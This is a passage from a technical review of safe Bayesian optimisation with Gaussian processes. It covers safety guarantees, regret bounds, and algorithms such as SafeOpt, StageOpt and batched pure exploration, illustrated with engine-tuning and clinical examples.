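The algorithm adds these inputs to the previous safe set. If the seed is safe and both constants are correct, every measured input is guaranteed to be safe, not just safe with high probability. The lengthscale, B and β no longer affect safety, so the user can tune them freely.

But L must also be known. The dip in the engine example has a maximum slope of about 2.4 MPa per 100 rpm. If the engineers know this and the noise stays below 0.3 MPa, a reading of 1.5 MPa certifies only the speeds within 50 rpm, which excludes the dip. If they assume a maximum slope of 0.5 MPa per 100 rpm, the same reading certifies all speeds within 240 rpm, including part of the dip. Estimating L from data doesn't help, because the readings used for the estimate must also be safe.

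Fiedler and colleagues reply that a limit L on the rate of change has a clear physical meaning, which an RKHS norm lacks, so an engineer can at least argue about it. This is an advantage, but their experiments make choosing L look easier than it is, because they computed slightly conservative values for artificial functions they already knew. An engineer with a poor idea of L would have to choose a larger value, and the safe set would grow more slowly. LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee of eventually exploring the reachable region, although they saw no case in which it got stuck. It also requires bounded noise, which rules out Gaussian noise.

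### One input, all readings, the whole set

Even with a correct model, "95% safe" can mean several things. It may be the probability that

- one particular input is safe,
- all the inputs measured during the experiment are safe,
- every input in the safe set is safe, or
- every point on a path between two inputs is safe.

An input that barely passes the test with β = 2 has a 97.7% probability of being safe. If the experimenter measures 100 such inputs and the model's errors at them are independent, the probability that all are safe is 10%. Readings deep inside the safe set are much less risky, but maximum-variance sampling often selects inputs near its edge.

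It is harder to guarantee that the whole estimated safe set is safe than that every measured input is, because the set also contains inputs that nobody has measured. In one dimension, the test may be close only at the set's two ends, but in several dimensions the boundary is a surface. If this surface has 100 regions with independent errors, the set contains an unsafe point with probability 90%, even though each input passes the test with a 97.7% probability of being safe. Only the measured inputs matter during the experiment, but engineers who hand over the safe set as an approved operating region need the guarantee for the whole set.

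In the experiments by Fiedler and colleagues, the interval with β = 2 failed at some input far more often than a run measured an unsafe input. Part of the difference arises because some of these failures are harmless, such as when the true value lies above the interval or is far from the safety threshold.

An interval that holds for all inputs and all steps simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, covers all four cases. If it holds, every point in the safe set is safe, and so is every reading taken in the set and every path that stays inside it. The theory uses large multipliers to get this stronger guarantee.

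### Safety along a path

The engine can't go from 2,000 to 2,500 rpm without crossing 2,250 rpm, whether or not the engineers take a reading there. Zimmer and colleagues check a whole ramp by drawing random functions from the model, which is slow when the safety limit is strict.

Tebbe and colleagues estimate a typical value instead of searching for rare violations. When the threshold is 0 and the predicted margin μ is positive all along the path, they compute the relative shortfall at every point for each random draw. This is the predicted margin minus the drawn margin, divided by the predicted margin. A shortfall of 1 means that the drawn margin is 0, so the path is unsafe exactly when the largest shortfall reaches 1.

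Let m be the median of this largest shortfall, and let r be the greatest value of σ/μ along the path. A theorem on Gaussian processes, the Borell–TIS inequality, limits how often the largest shortfall can rise far above its median. It gives

probability that the path is unsafe ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/r)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A median needs few draws. With 100 draws, it lies between about the 40th and the 60th value in order of size, with 95% confidence, however strict the safety limit is.

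Suppose a ramp passes five settings with independent errors, each with a predicted margin of 3 MPa and a standard deviation of 1 MPa. The probability of a violation is 0.13% at any one setting and 0.67% for the whole ramp. The median of the largest shortfall is 0.38, so the inequality gives an upper limit of 3.1% on the probability for the ramp. If the permitted probability is 1%, the ramp is safe enough but fails the test based on the inequality.

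For this reason, Tebbe and colleagues use the inequality only to accept ramps. They also count violations among the same draws, and stop as soon as either method reaches a decision. The probability that this combined test wrongly accepts an unsafe ramp is at most a small value that the user chooses. On a standard test function with a permitted probability of 0.1%, tests that used the inequality allowed up to 6.5 times as many exploration steps in the same computing time. The combined test also gave a more accurate model of the fuel system than direct simulation when the limit was 1% or stricter.

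Both methods compute the probability under the model, so neither protects against a wrong lengthscale. In the engine example, the predicted margin at 2,250 rpm is 8.6 standard deviations above zero, and a ramp across the dip would pass even the strictest test.

### Systems that change with time

Engines wear and sensors collect dirt, so a setting that was safe last week may not be safe today. If the Gaussian process includes time as an input, with its own lengthscale, a certificate expires as the measurement ages. In the previous section, a reading of 1.0 MPa at 2,000 rpm certified speeds up to 0.46 lengthscales away. By the same calculation, it certifies 2,000 rpm itself for 0.46 lengthscales of time. If the time lengthscale is ten hours, the engineers must measure again within 4.6 hours. Without time as an input, certificates do not expire with age, and a method that keeps all earlier safe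 sets will go on using inputs that have become dangerous.

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, tested models with time as an input. In one simulation, the safe area shrank to about half its size while the range of the function's values grew more than 150-fold. After eight initial readings, the algorithm took one reading at each of 100 time steps, and each had to be safe with a probability of at least 97.7%. Only 96.2% to 96.5% of the readings were safe with each of the three selection rules tested. In a second simulation, where the system changed periodically, more than 99.5% were safe.

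Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer point out that the 97.7% refers to independently drawn inputs, while the algorithm chooses its inputs using earlier data. This can't fully explain the shortfall. If the model's probabilities were correct given the data so far, each chosen input would be safe with at least 97.7% probability, so on average at least 97.7% of the chosen inputs would be safe, whether or not they were independent. Dependence would only make violations cluster. The shortfall suggests that the model was sometimes wrong, which is plausible for a function that changed so much. The algorithm also re-estimated the kernel's settings after every reading. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer acknowledge that this strongly affects safety when there is little data, but in their experience it still works better than fixed settings.

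Drift also changes which readings are worth taking. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer extended the average-variance rule described earlier to also count the variance in future states. They adapted the rule to a simulated fuel system whose pressure depends on earlier settings. The adapted rule needed 250 readings to match the accuracy of maximum-variance sampling after 1,000. Of its readings, 99.2% were safe, compared with 97.5% for maximum-variance sampling. When they removed the periodic change from their other simulation, maximum-variance sampling did better.

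### What newer bounds assume instead

Several recent methods relax one of the assumptions at the start of this section, but each needs something else in its place.

The assumption about noise is the easiest to relax. The bounds by Teutsch and colleagues also cover noise that is correlated between readings, if the user can supply an upper limit on the correlations. The less the user knows about the noise, the wider the intervals. For intervals that cover 1,000 grid points simultaneously with 95% confidence, the multiplier on the noise term is 4.8 if the noise has Gaussian-like tails but 200 if only the variance is known. The kernel and B must still be correct, and a violation can still occur somewhere in the run with probability δ. The proofs also assume that the measured inputs are fixed, so they don't directly cover a loop in which earlier noise influences the next input.

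Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, assume that the noise can be simulated. For each reading, they draw many random noise values and use the largest as a limit on the real one. With a single unknown function, 459 draws give 99% confidence that the next noise value exceeds the limit with probability at most 1%. This works for heavy-tailed noise and for noise that depends on the input. Their intervals still require the RKHS norm, and the permitted failure probability applies to each step separately, so the total risk can grow over a long experiment. Their multiplier also includes the combined size of all the noise limits so far, which grows roughly like the square root of the number of readings.

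A wrong norm or a wrong smoothness assumption is harder to deal with. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* applies simulated draws to the unknown function itself. The user specifies a random model that generates whole functions, possibly with jumps. The algorithm draws many functions, adjusts each to fit the data, and takes the lowest and highest values at each input as the confidence limits. For one function on a grid of 100 inputs, about 4,700 draws give 99% confidence that the probability of the true function leaving these limits anywhere on the grid is at most 5%.

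This method needs neither B nor L. In a test on a real pendulum, it tuned a controller without any safety violation. But the guarantee requires the true function to behave like one more random draw, and it holds on average over such functions, not for every function in a class. For the engine, the method would exclude the dip only if the engineers' random model produced narrow dips often enough for some to appear among the draws. The engineers would again have to anticipate the resonance, although a random model of resonances may be easier to write down than a norm.

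The remaining option is to correct the multiplier during the experiment. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* does this by checking after each reading whether the input was safe. The algorithm widens the intervals by a large step after a violation and narrows them by a small step after a safe reading. If the target is one violation in 20 readings, the widening step is 19 times the narrowing step, so the two cancel out when 5% of the readings are unsafe. When violations accumulate, the algorithm falls back to the safe seed.

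The long-run rate of violations then stays near the target regardless of the kernel, lengthscale or norm of s. The method needs a truly safe seed and reliable information about whether each reading was safe. Unless the target is zero, the method allows violations by design, so it can't be used where a single violation would destroy the machine.

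## If the safe set is fixed, does learning the function everywhere find its best point?

It does, given enough readings. Suppose the prediction μ is within e of the true function f at every input in the safe set. Let x* be the best input and x̂ the input with the highest prediction, which the engineers recommend. Then

f(x*) ≤ μ(x*) + e ≤ μ(x̂) + e ≤ f(x̂) + 2e

The first and last steps use the accuracy of the prediction, and the middle step holds because no input has a higher prediction than x̂. The simple regret is therefore at most 2e, whatever the shape of the safe set and however many local peaks the function has. On a fixed set, maximum-variance sampling shrinks the worst-case uncertainty, so e shrinks too, and the method can't get stuck on a local peak.

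### The guarantee for the recommended input

Vakili and colleagues made this argument precise. With high probability, the simple regret after N readings is at most

(β₁ + β₂) · max σ_N(x) + 2/√N

The multiplier β₁ only has to cover the best input x*, because x* doesn't depend on the noise. The recommended input does, so its multiplier β₂ has to cover a fine grid over the whole region. The last term allows for the distance between an input and the nearest grid point. The linear example has 1,000 candidate inputs, so it needs no grid. With 100 readings, B = 2 and R = λ, the multipliers for 95% confidence are 4.7 and 6.6. The worst-case standard deviation is 0.014, so the function's value at the recommended input is within 0.16 of its best value.

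The worst-case standard deviation is at most of order √(γ_N/N), so the simple regret is also at most of that order, apart from logarithmic factors. For a Matérn kernel, this bound is N^(−ν/(2ν + d)). To bring the regret down to ε, the engineers need about (1/ε)^(2 + d/ν) readings.

Vakili and colleagues note that this matches lower bounds by Scarlett and colleagues (2017) and by Cai and Scarlett (2020), so no method can guarantee a better order. A rough calculation shows where the lower bound comes from. Suppose f is zero except for one bump of height ε. The limit on the norm requires the bump to be at least about ε^(1/ν) wide, so it could be in about (1/ε)^(d/ν) separate places. Detecting it in any one place takes about 1/ε² noisy readings, and multiplying the two numbers gives the bound. Any method has to search the whole region for such a bump, so learning the function everywhere takes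 the same order of readings as finding the best point.

The bound on γ_N that Vakili and colleagues used for Matérn kernels has a flaw. Takeno and Iwazaki (2026) explain in *Improved Regret Analysis for Parallel Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* that correcting it adds only logarithmic factors.

Iwazaki and Takeno extended the guarantee in three ways:

- **No noise.** The simple regret falls like N^(−ν/d) for a Matérn kernel, which is nearly the best possible rate. For the squared-exponential kernel it falls faster than any power of N.
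- **Large norms.** In the formula above, the regret bound grows in proportion to B. They set the model's noise variance in proportion to 1/B², because a function of norm B with noise variance R² is as hard to learn as a function of norm 1 with noise variance R²/B². For a Matérn kernel the bound then grows only like B^(d/(2ν + d)), which matches the known lower bound. With ν = 2.5 and two inputs, a norm ten times larger roughly doubles the bound.
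- **Changing noise.** If the noise variance changes between readings and the experimenter learns each value afterwards, the bound depends on the sum of the variances. With a squared-exponential kernel and a sum that stays bounded, the regret falls like 1/N instead of 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Theory and practice

Vakili and colleagues also ran experiments comparing the average simple regret of maximum-variance sampling with that of three standard methods. The first, GP-UCB, measures the input with the highest upper confidence bound, μ + βσ. The second measures the input most likely to improve on the best result so far, and the third measures the input with the largest expected improvement. To make test functions on the interval from 0 to 1, they drew values from a Gaussian process at 100 random points and used the resulting posterior mean as the true function. The kernel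 was squared-exponential or Matérn with ν = 2.5, in both cases with a lengthscale of 0.2, and the noise was Gaussian or heavier-tailed Laplace. They averaged regret over 25 runs on these functions, and over 50 runs each on two standard test functions, Rosenbrock and Hartman3.

The paper states that neither the theorem nor the experiments prove that maximum-variance sampling is better in practice. GP-UCB may have a higher simple regret because it spends too many readings on a local peak, or because its multiplier is too cautious. The experiments used the theoretical multiplier instead of the smaller constant that practitioners usually pick, so they are weak evidence about how GP-UCB performs in practice.

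Takeno and Iwazaki are more negative, describing methods based on maximum-variance sampling as nearly optimal in theory but often ineffective in practice. They study Thompson sampling, which draws a random function from the model and measures where that function is highest. If Q readings are still in progress when the experimenter has to choose the next one, the usual regret bounds are multiplied by a factor that depends on Q. An earlier approach avoided this factor by starting with a phase of maximum-variance sampling. Takeno and Iwazaki prove that Thompson sampling avoids it without that phase, so the delay only adds a term to the bound.

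### The cost of the readings themselves

Simple regret does not measure how good the inputs were during the experiment. This is reasonable on a test bench, where a poor but safe setting wastes only the time for one reading, but less so if the engine is already in use and every poor setting burns extra fuel.

Vakili and colleagues acknowledge that the cumulative regret of maximum-variance sampling grows in proportion to the number of readings. The plan doesn't depend on the measured values, so the share of readings at poor inputs doesn't fall as the engineers learn which inputs are poor.

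Bubeck and Munos (2008) proved in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* that, for a finite number of options, a smaller cumulative regret R_n forces a larger simple regret. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states that the simple regret is at least exp(−C·R_n) for some positive constant C. If R_n grows only like log n, the simple regret can't fall faster than some power of n. It can fall exponentially if the method keeps measuring inferior options, because this keeps improving its estimates of the close competitors. An experimenter who cares only about the final choice should therefore accept some poor readings, but most of the poor readings in maximum-variance sampling don't help with that choice.

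### A hundred unrelated settings

Suppose an engineer can choose among 100 settings, all known to be safe, and the value at one setting gives no information about the others. The noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 1, so the average of n readings at a setting has a standard deviation of 1/√n. The engineer uses an interval of three standard deviations on each side of the average, which gives a half-width of 3/√n. The true value is 0 at 98 settings, 0.9 at one and 1.0 at another. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the averages equal the true values.

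Maximum-variance sampling samples the settings in turn, because the one with the fewest readings is always the most uncertain. The intervals of the best two settings stop overlapping when 6/√n is less than 0.1, which takes n = 3,601 readings at each. Since the method samples all 100 settings equally, it needs 100 × 3,601 = 360,100 readings in total.

Now suppose that after each round the engineer drops every setting whose interval lies entirely below the leader's. The 98 poor settings are 1.0 below the leader, so they drop out when 6/√n is less than 1, after 37 readings each, leaving only the best two.

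| | Equal precision | Dropping poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Readings at the 98 poor settings | 352,898 | 3,626 |
| Readings at the best two | 7,202 | 7,202 |
| Total readings | 360,100 | 10,828 |
| Cumulative regret | 353,258 | 3,986 |

Both methods end with the same evidence about the best two settings, but measuring every setting equally precisely takes 33 times as many readings. The extra readings determine the values of the 98 poor settings to within 0.05, although the engineer could already rule them out when their values were known to within 0.49.

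With real noise, the averages differ from the true values, so separation can take up to about four times as many readings, even if every interval contains its true value. This applies to both methods and hardly changes the ratio. A less strict standard reduces the advantage of dropping. If the engineer only wants a 95% chance that the setting with the highest average is the best one, 542 readings at each of the top two are enough, which brings the totals to 54,200 with equal precision and about 4,700 with dropping.

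An inferior setting whose gap from the best is Δ is dropped after about 36/Δ² readings, so the total is roughly 36 times the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior settings, plus the readings at the best one. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* uses the same sum to measure how hard it is to identify the best option. Here the sum is 198. Learning every setting to equal precision means measuring all 100 as though they had the smallest gap, 0.1, which raises the sum to 100 × 1/0.1² = 10,000.

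If the other 99 settings all had the value 0.9, dropping settings would save nothing, because none would drop out before its 3,601st reading. A guarantee for the hardest function covers such cases, so maximum-variance sampling can be optimal in the worst case and still take 33 times too many readings in an easier one. *Instance-Dependent Regret Analysis of Kernelized Bandits* (2022) makes this criticism of worst-case results in general. The lower bounds don't limit what an algorithm can achieve on a particular function, and the upper bounds don't improve when the function is easy. The paper proposes an algorithm that keeps a nearly optimal worst-case guarantee and does better on easier functions. Maximum-variance sampling on a fixed set can't adapt to easier functions.

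### When the settings are correlated

The hundred settings are an extreme case because the engineer learns about only one setting from each reading. With a smooth kernel, the engineer also learns about neighbouring settings, so learning all 100 takes fewer readings and searching only for the best one saves less.

Suppose the settings form groups of equal or nearly equal size, and all the settings in a group have the same value. One group has the value 1.0, another has 0.9 and the rest have 0. If the engineer knows which settings belong to each group, a reading at any setting counts as a reading for its whole group.

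| Independent groups | Equal precision | Dropping poor groups | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360,100 | 10,828 | 33 |
| 10 | 36,010 | 7,498 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 10,803 | 7,239 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 7,202 | 7,202 | 1 |

A real kernel doesn't produce sharp groups, but the number of lengthscales that fit into the safe set plays a similar role. If the set is only one or two lengthscales wide, the engineers lose little by learning the function everywhere. If it is many lengthscales wide or has many dimensions, most readings are too far from the best input to give any information about it.

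How much of the region could still contain the best point also depends on the shape of the peak. Suppose the region has sides of length 1 and the function falls from a central peak by four times the squared distance. Inputs whose values are within 0.04 of the best make up 20% of the region in one dimension, 3% in two and 0.005% in five. Once the engineers have found the peak, spreading further readings over the whole region is very inefficient in five dimensions, unless the lengthscale is long enough for distant readings to help.

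### Measuring only where the best input could be

Srinivas and colleagues proposed GP-UCB as a replacement for maximum-variance sampling in optimisation. One can also keep the rule and shrink the region to which it applies. Li and Scarlett (2021), in *Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization with Few Batches*, do this with an algorithm called Batched Pure Exploration (BPE). It starts with all the available inputs as candidates and repeats four steps:

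1. Plan a batch of readings by maximum-variance sampling among the candidates, as if there were no earlier data.
2. Take all the readings in the batch.
3. Compute confidence intervals for f from this batch alone.
4. Drop every candidate whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound.

An input that fails the last test can't be the best if the intervals are correct. Because the algorithm ignores earlier batches, it can use the narrower intervals for planned designs.

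The surviving candidates are all nearly as good as the best. Suppose every interval has a half-width of at most w. A survivor's upper bound is at most 2w above its true value, and the lower bound at the best input is at most 2w below the best value. The survivor's upper bound is at least as high as that lower bound, so its true value is within 4w of the best value. Every reading in the next batch therefore has regret of at most 4w.

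Each batch is longer than the one before, because its readings cost less. For a total of T readings, batch i has N_i = √(T·N_{i−1}) readings, rounded up, with N_0 = 1. For T = 1,000, the batches have 32, 179 and 424 readings, and the last one has the remaining 365. After a batch of N_{i−1} readings, w is of order √(γ_T/N_{i−1}), up to the multiplier. The regret of the next batch is then at most of order

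√(T·N_{i−1}) · √(γ_T/N_{i−1}) = √(T·γ_T)

The length of the previous batch cancels, so every batch after the first has the same bound on its regret, and the first adds only about √T. The number of batches grows extremely slowly with T, and a million readings need at most six. Apart from logarithmic factors, the cumulative regret is therefore of order √(Tγ_T), which is nearly the best possible for the common kernels. The standard bound for GP-UCB is of order γ_T√T. For a Matérn kernel with ν = 2.5 and five inputs, that bound grows in proportion to T, whereas the bound for BPE grows like T^0.75.

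Li and Scarlett also show how much the experimenter gains from each chance to drop candidates. With a squared-exponential kernel and a fixed number of batches, the cumulative regret grows like a power of T, up to logarithmic factors:

| Batches | Power of T |
|---|---|
| 1 (plain maximum-variance sampling) | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.53 |
| no fixed limit | 0.50 |

No algorithm that fixes its batch lengths in advance can achieve a lower power with the same number of batches. Most of the improvement comes from looking at the data once partway through the experiment. This suits test benches where engineers prepare a day's readings in advance.

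Iwazaki and Takeno prove that, when readings are noiseless, the same kind of algorithm has cumulative regret of order log T with a squared-exponential kernel or a Matérn kernel whose ν is greater than d.

The practical evidence for BPE is limited. Li and Scarlett tested it on two artificial functions of two inputs, with 1,000 readings on a 50 × 50 grid and ten runs each. GP-UCB had the lowest cumulative regret on both functions when its multiplier was roughly tuned for each function and kept constant. They expected this, since GP-UCB can adjust its choices after every reading. Its results varied widely between runs on the function with a single clear peak, which they attributed to a multiplier that was sometimes too small. When the multiplier increased during the run, as theory recommends, GP-UCB did much worse on the second function, which had several peaks of nearly equal height. BPE uses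 only the data from the latest batch, but using the data from all batches gave similar regret.

Dropping candidates also makes the result more sensitive to a wrong model. If the lengthscale is too long, the algorithm may drop the best input. It won't measure that input after dropping it, so it can't correct the mistake. Maximum-variance sampling over the whole set will eventually return to the area. Dropping candidates also leaves the engineers with a model that is accurate only near the best settings, which isn't enough if they need it for calibration.

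### When only the constraint is measured

All these guarantees apply to the function the experimenter measures. If the experimenter measures only the constraint s, the model may become accurate for s everywhere in the safe set and still provide no information about f.

Suppose the engineers want the setting with the lowest fuel consumption but measure only the pressure. Even if they know the pressure exactly at every safe setting, fuel consumption could still follow any pattern. In a model that treats the two quantities as independent, the standard deviation of f stays at its initial value everywhere, and the model predicts the same f at every setting. If f has the values from the 100-setting example, choosing the setting with the largest safety margin is no better than choosing at random. The engineers have a 1% chance of picking the best setting, and their expected simple regret is 0.981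 on a scale where the best value is 1.

Knowing s helps if the engineers also know how f depends on s. When the objective is the pressure itself, one model covers both. If f and s have a correlation of 0.9 at each input in a shared model, knowing s exactly reduces the standard deviation of f from 1 to 0.44. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation falls only to 0.87. The engineers also need to know the correlation, and estimating it takes readings of f.

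Recording both quantities at inputs chosen by the uncertainty of s does provide information about f, but the spacing may be wrong for f. In an earlier example, five readings on an interval reduced the worst-case standard deviation to 0.245 for a lengthscale of 0.2. If f has a lengthscale of 0.1, the same readings leave a standard deviation of about 0.80 in the widest gap, and the best setting could easily lie there.

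## How should points be chosen when the best safe point may lie outside the known safe set?

The guarantees for a fixed set compare the recommended input only with other inputs in that set. If the best safe input lies outside it, the engineers first have to enlarge the set until it includes that input.

### What a safe method can reach

No safe method can promise to find the best of all the safe inputs, because it may have no way to certify some of them. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, therefore defined a more modest target. They assume a finite set of inputs and a known Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast s can change with distance. They also assume that repeated readings can determine s at any certified input to within ε. One step of expansion then adds to a set S every input x for which

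s(x′) − ε − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for some x′ in S

The newly added inputs are safe to measure, so the step can be repeated from the larger set. The reachable safe set is the set obtained once further steps add nothing. It depends on the seed, on s, on L and on ε, but not on how the experimenter chooses the readings. The best value in this set is the fair standard for judging any safe method.

Suppose the inputs lie on a line from 0 to 20, the threshold is 0, L is 1, and s equals 1 everywhere. The engineers have certified the interval from 0 to 10. An exact reading at x gives s(x) = 1, which certifies every point up to x + 1. Ten readings, at 10, 11, ..., 19, therefore certify the whole line.

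The accuracy ε matters where the safety margin is small. In a variant of the example, s falls to 0.05 at x = 15 and rises again beyond it, with a slope of 1 on each side, so every input is still safe. If the engineers can learn s only to within 0.1, certification stops at 14.95 and they never reach the far side. If they can learn it to within 0.02, certification passes x = 15 and continues. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a multiplier of 2, an accuracy of 0.1 takes 4 readings at one input, and 0.02 takes 100.

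### Readings that cannot extend the set

In the earlier case where s equals 1 everywhere and the certified interval runs from 0 to 10, a reading at 5 certifies inputs only up to 6, all of which the engineers have already certified. Only readings above 9, in the last tenth of the interval, can extend the set.

Maximum-variance sampling still takes readings inside the known safe set, even when the best safe point may lie outside it. Suppose the known safe set runs from 0 to 10, the model has a squared-exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1, and the first reading is at 5. The rule takes the next two readings at the ends, 0 and 10. The reading at 10 extends the safe set to 11, but the model's standard deviation σ is only 0.80 at 11, compared with nearly 1 in the middle of the two wide gaps between readings. The fourth and fifth readings therefore go to 2.5 and 7.5, and the rule returns to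 the edge only for the sixth. After five readings the safe set reaches 11, whereas five readings at the advancing edge would have extended it to 15.

The share of useless inputs is smaller in several dimensions, because more of the volume lies near the boundary. But the boundary is also very large, so a method that spreads its readings over all of it may still take a long time to advance toward the best input.

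### How SafeOpt chooses

SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed, restricts the choice to readings that could serve some purpose. Their version uses a single function as both objective and constraint. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute a confidence interval at every input from the Gaussian process, and intersect it with all earlier intervals for that input. The intervals can then only become narrower. Write l(x) and u(x) for the two ends.
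2. Update the safe set. An input x′ enters if some certified input x has l(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders. A certified input x is an expander if u(x) − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h for at least one input x′ outside the safe set. If the value at x turned out to be as high as the model allows, it would certify something new.
4. Find the possible maximisers. A certified input x is one of these if u(x) is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the safe set.
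5. Measure the input with the widest interval among the expanders and the possible maximisers.

The recommended input is the one with the highest lower bound. If the widest interval in step 5 is no wider than ε, the experimenter can stop.

SafeOpt's last step is still maximum-variance sampling, but over a smaller set of inputs. Suppose that in the example the interval for s runs from 0 to 2 at every certified input, so the expanders are the inputs above 8. Suppose also that f is a separate function and the engineers already know that the best certified input is between 3 and 4. SafeOpt would then sample the most uncertain input in these two ranges, which together make up 3 of the 10 units. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* extended SafeOpt to cases like this, where f and s are separate functions.

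If the objective were s itself, SafeOpt would behave like maximum-variance sampling here. All the values are equal, so as long as the intervals were correct, no input's upper bound could fall below another's lower bound, and every certified input would remain a possible maximiser. SafeOpt has an advantage only when the function varies enough to rule inputs out.

### The guarantee and its size

SafeOpt's theorem has two parts that hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Every measured input is safe, and after enough readings the recommended input is within ε of the best reachable value. With β_t as the multiplier of σ (Sui and colleagues write its square as β_t), enough readings means the smallest t for which

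t / (β_t² γ_t) ≥ 8(|R| + 1) / (ε² log(1 + 1/λ²))

Here |R| is the number of inputs in the reachable safe set when ε is 0.

The proof adapts the argument for a fixed region. An interval has width 2βσ, so the earlier limit on the sum of the variances limits the sum of the squared widths to 8β²γ/log(1 + 1/λ²). While the safe set stays the same, the intervals only narrow and the two groups of candidates only shrink. After n readings in such a stretch, the greatest squared width is therefore at most this limit divided by n. Once the expanders' intervals are narrower than ε, either the next reading enlarges the set or nothing reachable remains outside it. Each enlargement adds at least one input, so there can be at most |R| stretches that end in an enlargement, and one more to find the best input.

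The factor |R| + 1 makes the guarantee very loose. Suppose half of a 50 × 50 grid is reachable, so |R| is 1,250. With λ² = 0.01, β = 7.3, γ = 10 and ε = 0.1, one stretch takes about 92,000 readings and the theorem requires about 115 million in total, even if β and γ stopped growing. A grid twice as fine in each direction would quadruple this number for the same function. The theorem shows that SafeOpt can't stop short of the reachable set if its assumptions are correct, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of how many readings a project needs.

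The multiplier of 7.3 comes from a later formula. With γ = 10, 100 readings and 95% confidence, the multiplier in the original theorem is above 1,100, which would prevent almost any experiment from starting.

Sui and colleagues note that one can also certify an input directly when its own lower bound reaches the threshold. The theorem then holds with the total number of inputs in place of |R| + 1.

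### What happens when the rule looks only for a high value

Maximum-variance sampling measures the most uncertain inputs even when they can't extend the safe set. Confining a standard optimisation rule to the safe set also fails, because the rule selects inputs for high reward and so skips low-value inputs that could extend the set.

Suppose f is a separate objective with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a lengthscale of 3. The best certified input is 3.5, where f is 2, and at the edge of the safe set, x = 10, f is 1. The true best input is 16, where f is 2.5. A reading at 10 extends the safe set to 11. After that reading, with a multiplier of 2, the upper bound for f at 11 is about 1.6, so GP-UCB, which measures the input with the highest upper bound, keeps choosing inputs near 3.5. The edge of the safe set stays at 11 however many readings the engineers take. SafeOpt would measure at 11,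 whatever the value of f there, because 11 is an expander.

Sui and colleagues tested this confined version of GP-UCB under the name Safe-UCB. They drew 100 random functions from a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel on a 50 × 50 grid, started from 100 random safe seeds for each function, and ran each method for 100 steps. They estimated L from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same model, so the assumptions held almost exactly. SafeOpt had lower average regret than Safe-UCB. In some runs, Safe-UCB got stuck at a local optimum because it never measured boundary inputs whose values were only slightly above the threshold. Both methods very rarely measured an unsafe input. Unconfined GP-UCB found better values than any in the reachable set, but it measured a number of unsafe inputs.

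The difference was much smaller on two sets of real data. One contained film ratings, and a recommendation counted as unsafe if the user rated the film below average. For a user who started from *Return of the Jedi*, both safe methods made four safe recommendations in a row, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe. SafeOpt reached slightly more films than Safe-UCB, but all the methods soon found a film with a top rating. The other data set recorded muscle responses to spinal stimulation in injured rats, with four numbers describing each electrode configuration. Both safe methods explored a large part of the reachable set, and their average responses were very close. None of these experiments included maximum-variance sampling confined to the safe set, so they support including an incentive to expand but don't measure how many samples SafeOpt saves compared with choosing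 the most uncertain input certified as safe.

How badly a confined rule does depends on whether the objective f and the constraint s are the same function. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* tests a different reward-seeking rule, max-value entropy search, which looks for the point where a reading would reveal most about the highest value of f. Over 50 random functions of two inputs, the confined rule did about as well as SafeOpt when f and s were the same. In that case, the edge of the certified set is often also a promising place to look for the optimum, so the rule expands the set as a side effect. When f and s were independent, the confined rule did very poorly, while SafeOpt's results hardly changed. In real projects the two are often different. For example, f might be fuel consumption and s might be pressure.

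### Expanding first and optimising later

SafeOpt compares the widths of intervals for f with those for s. This makes little sense if f is in litres per hour and s in megapascals, because changing the units could change which point it measures next. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the comparison by expanding the safe set before optimising f. Their algorithm, StageOpt, starts by measuring only expanders, choosing the one with the widest interval for s each time. When the expanders' intervals are narrow enough, it switches to GP-UCB inside the set it has found. The first stage doesn't need measurements of f, so in a clinical trial doctors could begin by asking a patient only about comfort.

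Its guarantee has the same structure. The first stage certifies the reachable set, and the bound on the number of readings this takes again contains the factor |R| + 1. The second stage finds an input whose value is within a chosen distance of the best in that set.

In simulations on a 25 × 25 grid, Sui and colleagues ran StageOpt and SafeOpt for 100 steps on 30 random combinations of functions, from ten safe seeds each. StageOpt's first stage ended once the safe set had not grown for ten steps, or after 80 steps at most. With one constraint and with three, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found good inputs sooner. The differences were small, and with one constraint both methods reached values close to 2.1. The simulations also probably favour StageOpt, because the safety functions varied only a tenth as much as the objective, and SafeOpt's comparison of confidence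 interval widths would be expected to work badly when scales differ this much.

The clinical test involved one patient with tetraplegia, who completed 564 gripping trials over ten weeks while StageOpt chose the stimulation pattern for 32 electrodes. It chose no unsafe pattern, and the physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. After about 400 trials, its patterns clearly outperformed the physicians' best choice. But the test had only one patient and no comparison group. The model also assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge, so part of the improvement could be due to recovery or practice.

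A separate first stage is wasteful when the best input is near the seed. In the example on the line, StageOpt would certify every input up to 20 even if early readings of f had already shown that the best input was at 3.5. A rule that ends the first stage after ten steps without growth can also switch to optimisation too early, if the safe set temporarily stops growing where the safety margin is thin, as at x = 15 above.

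### Measuring what a reading reveals about outside inputs

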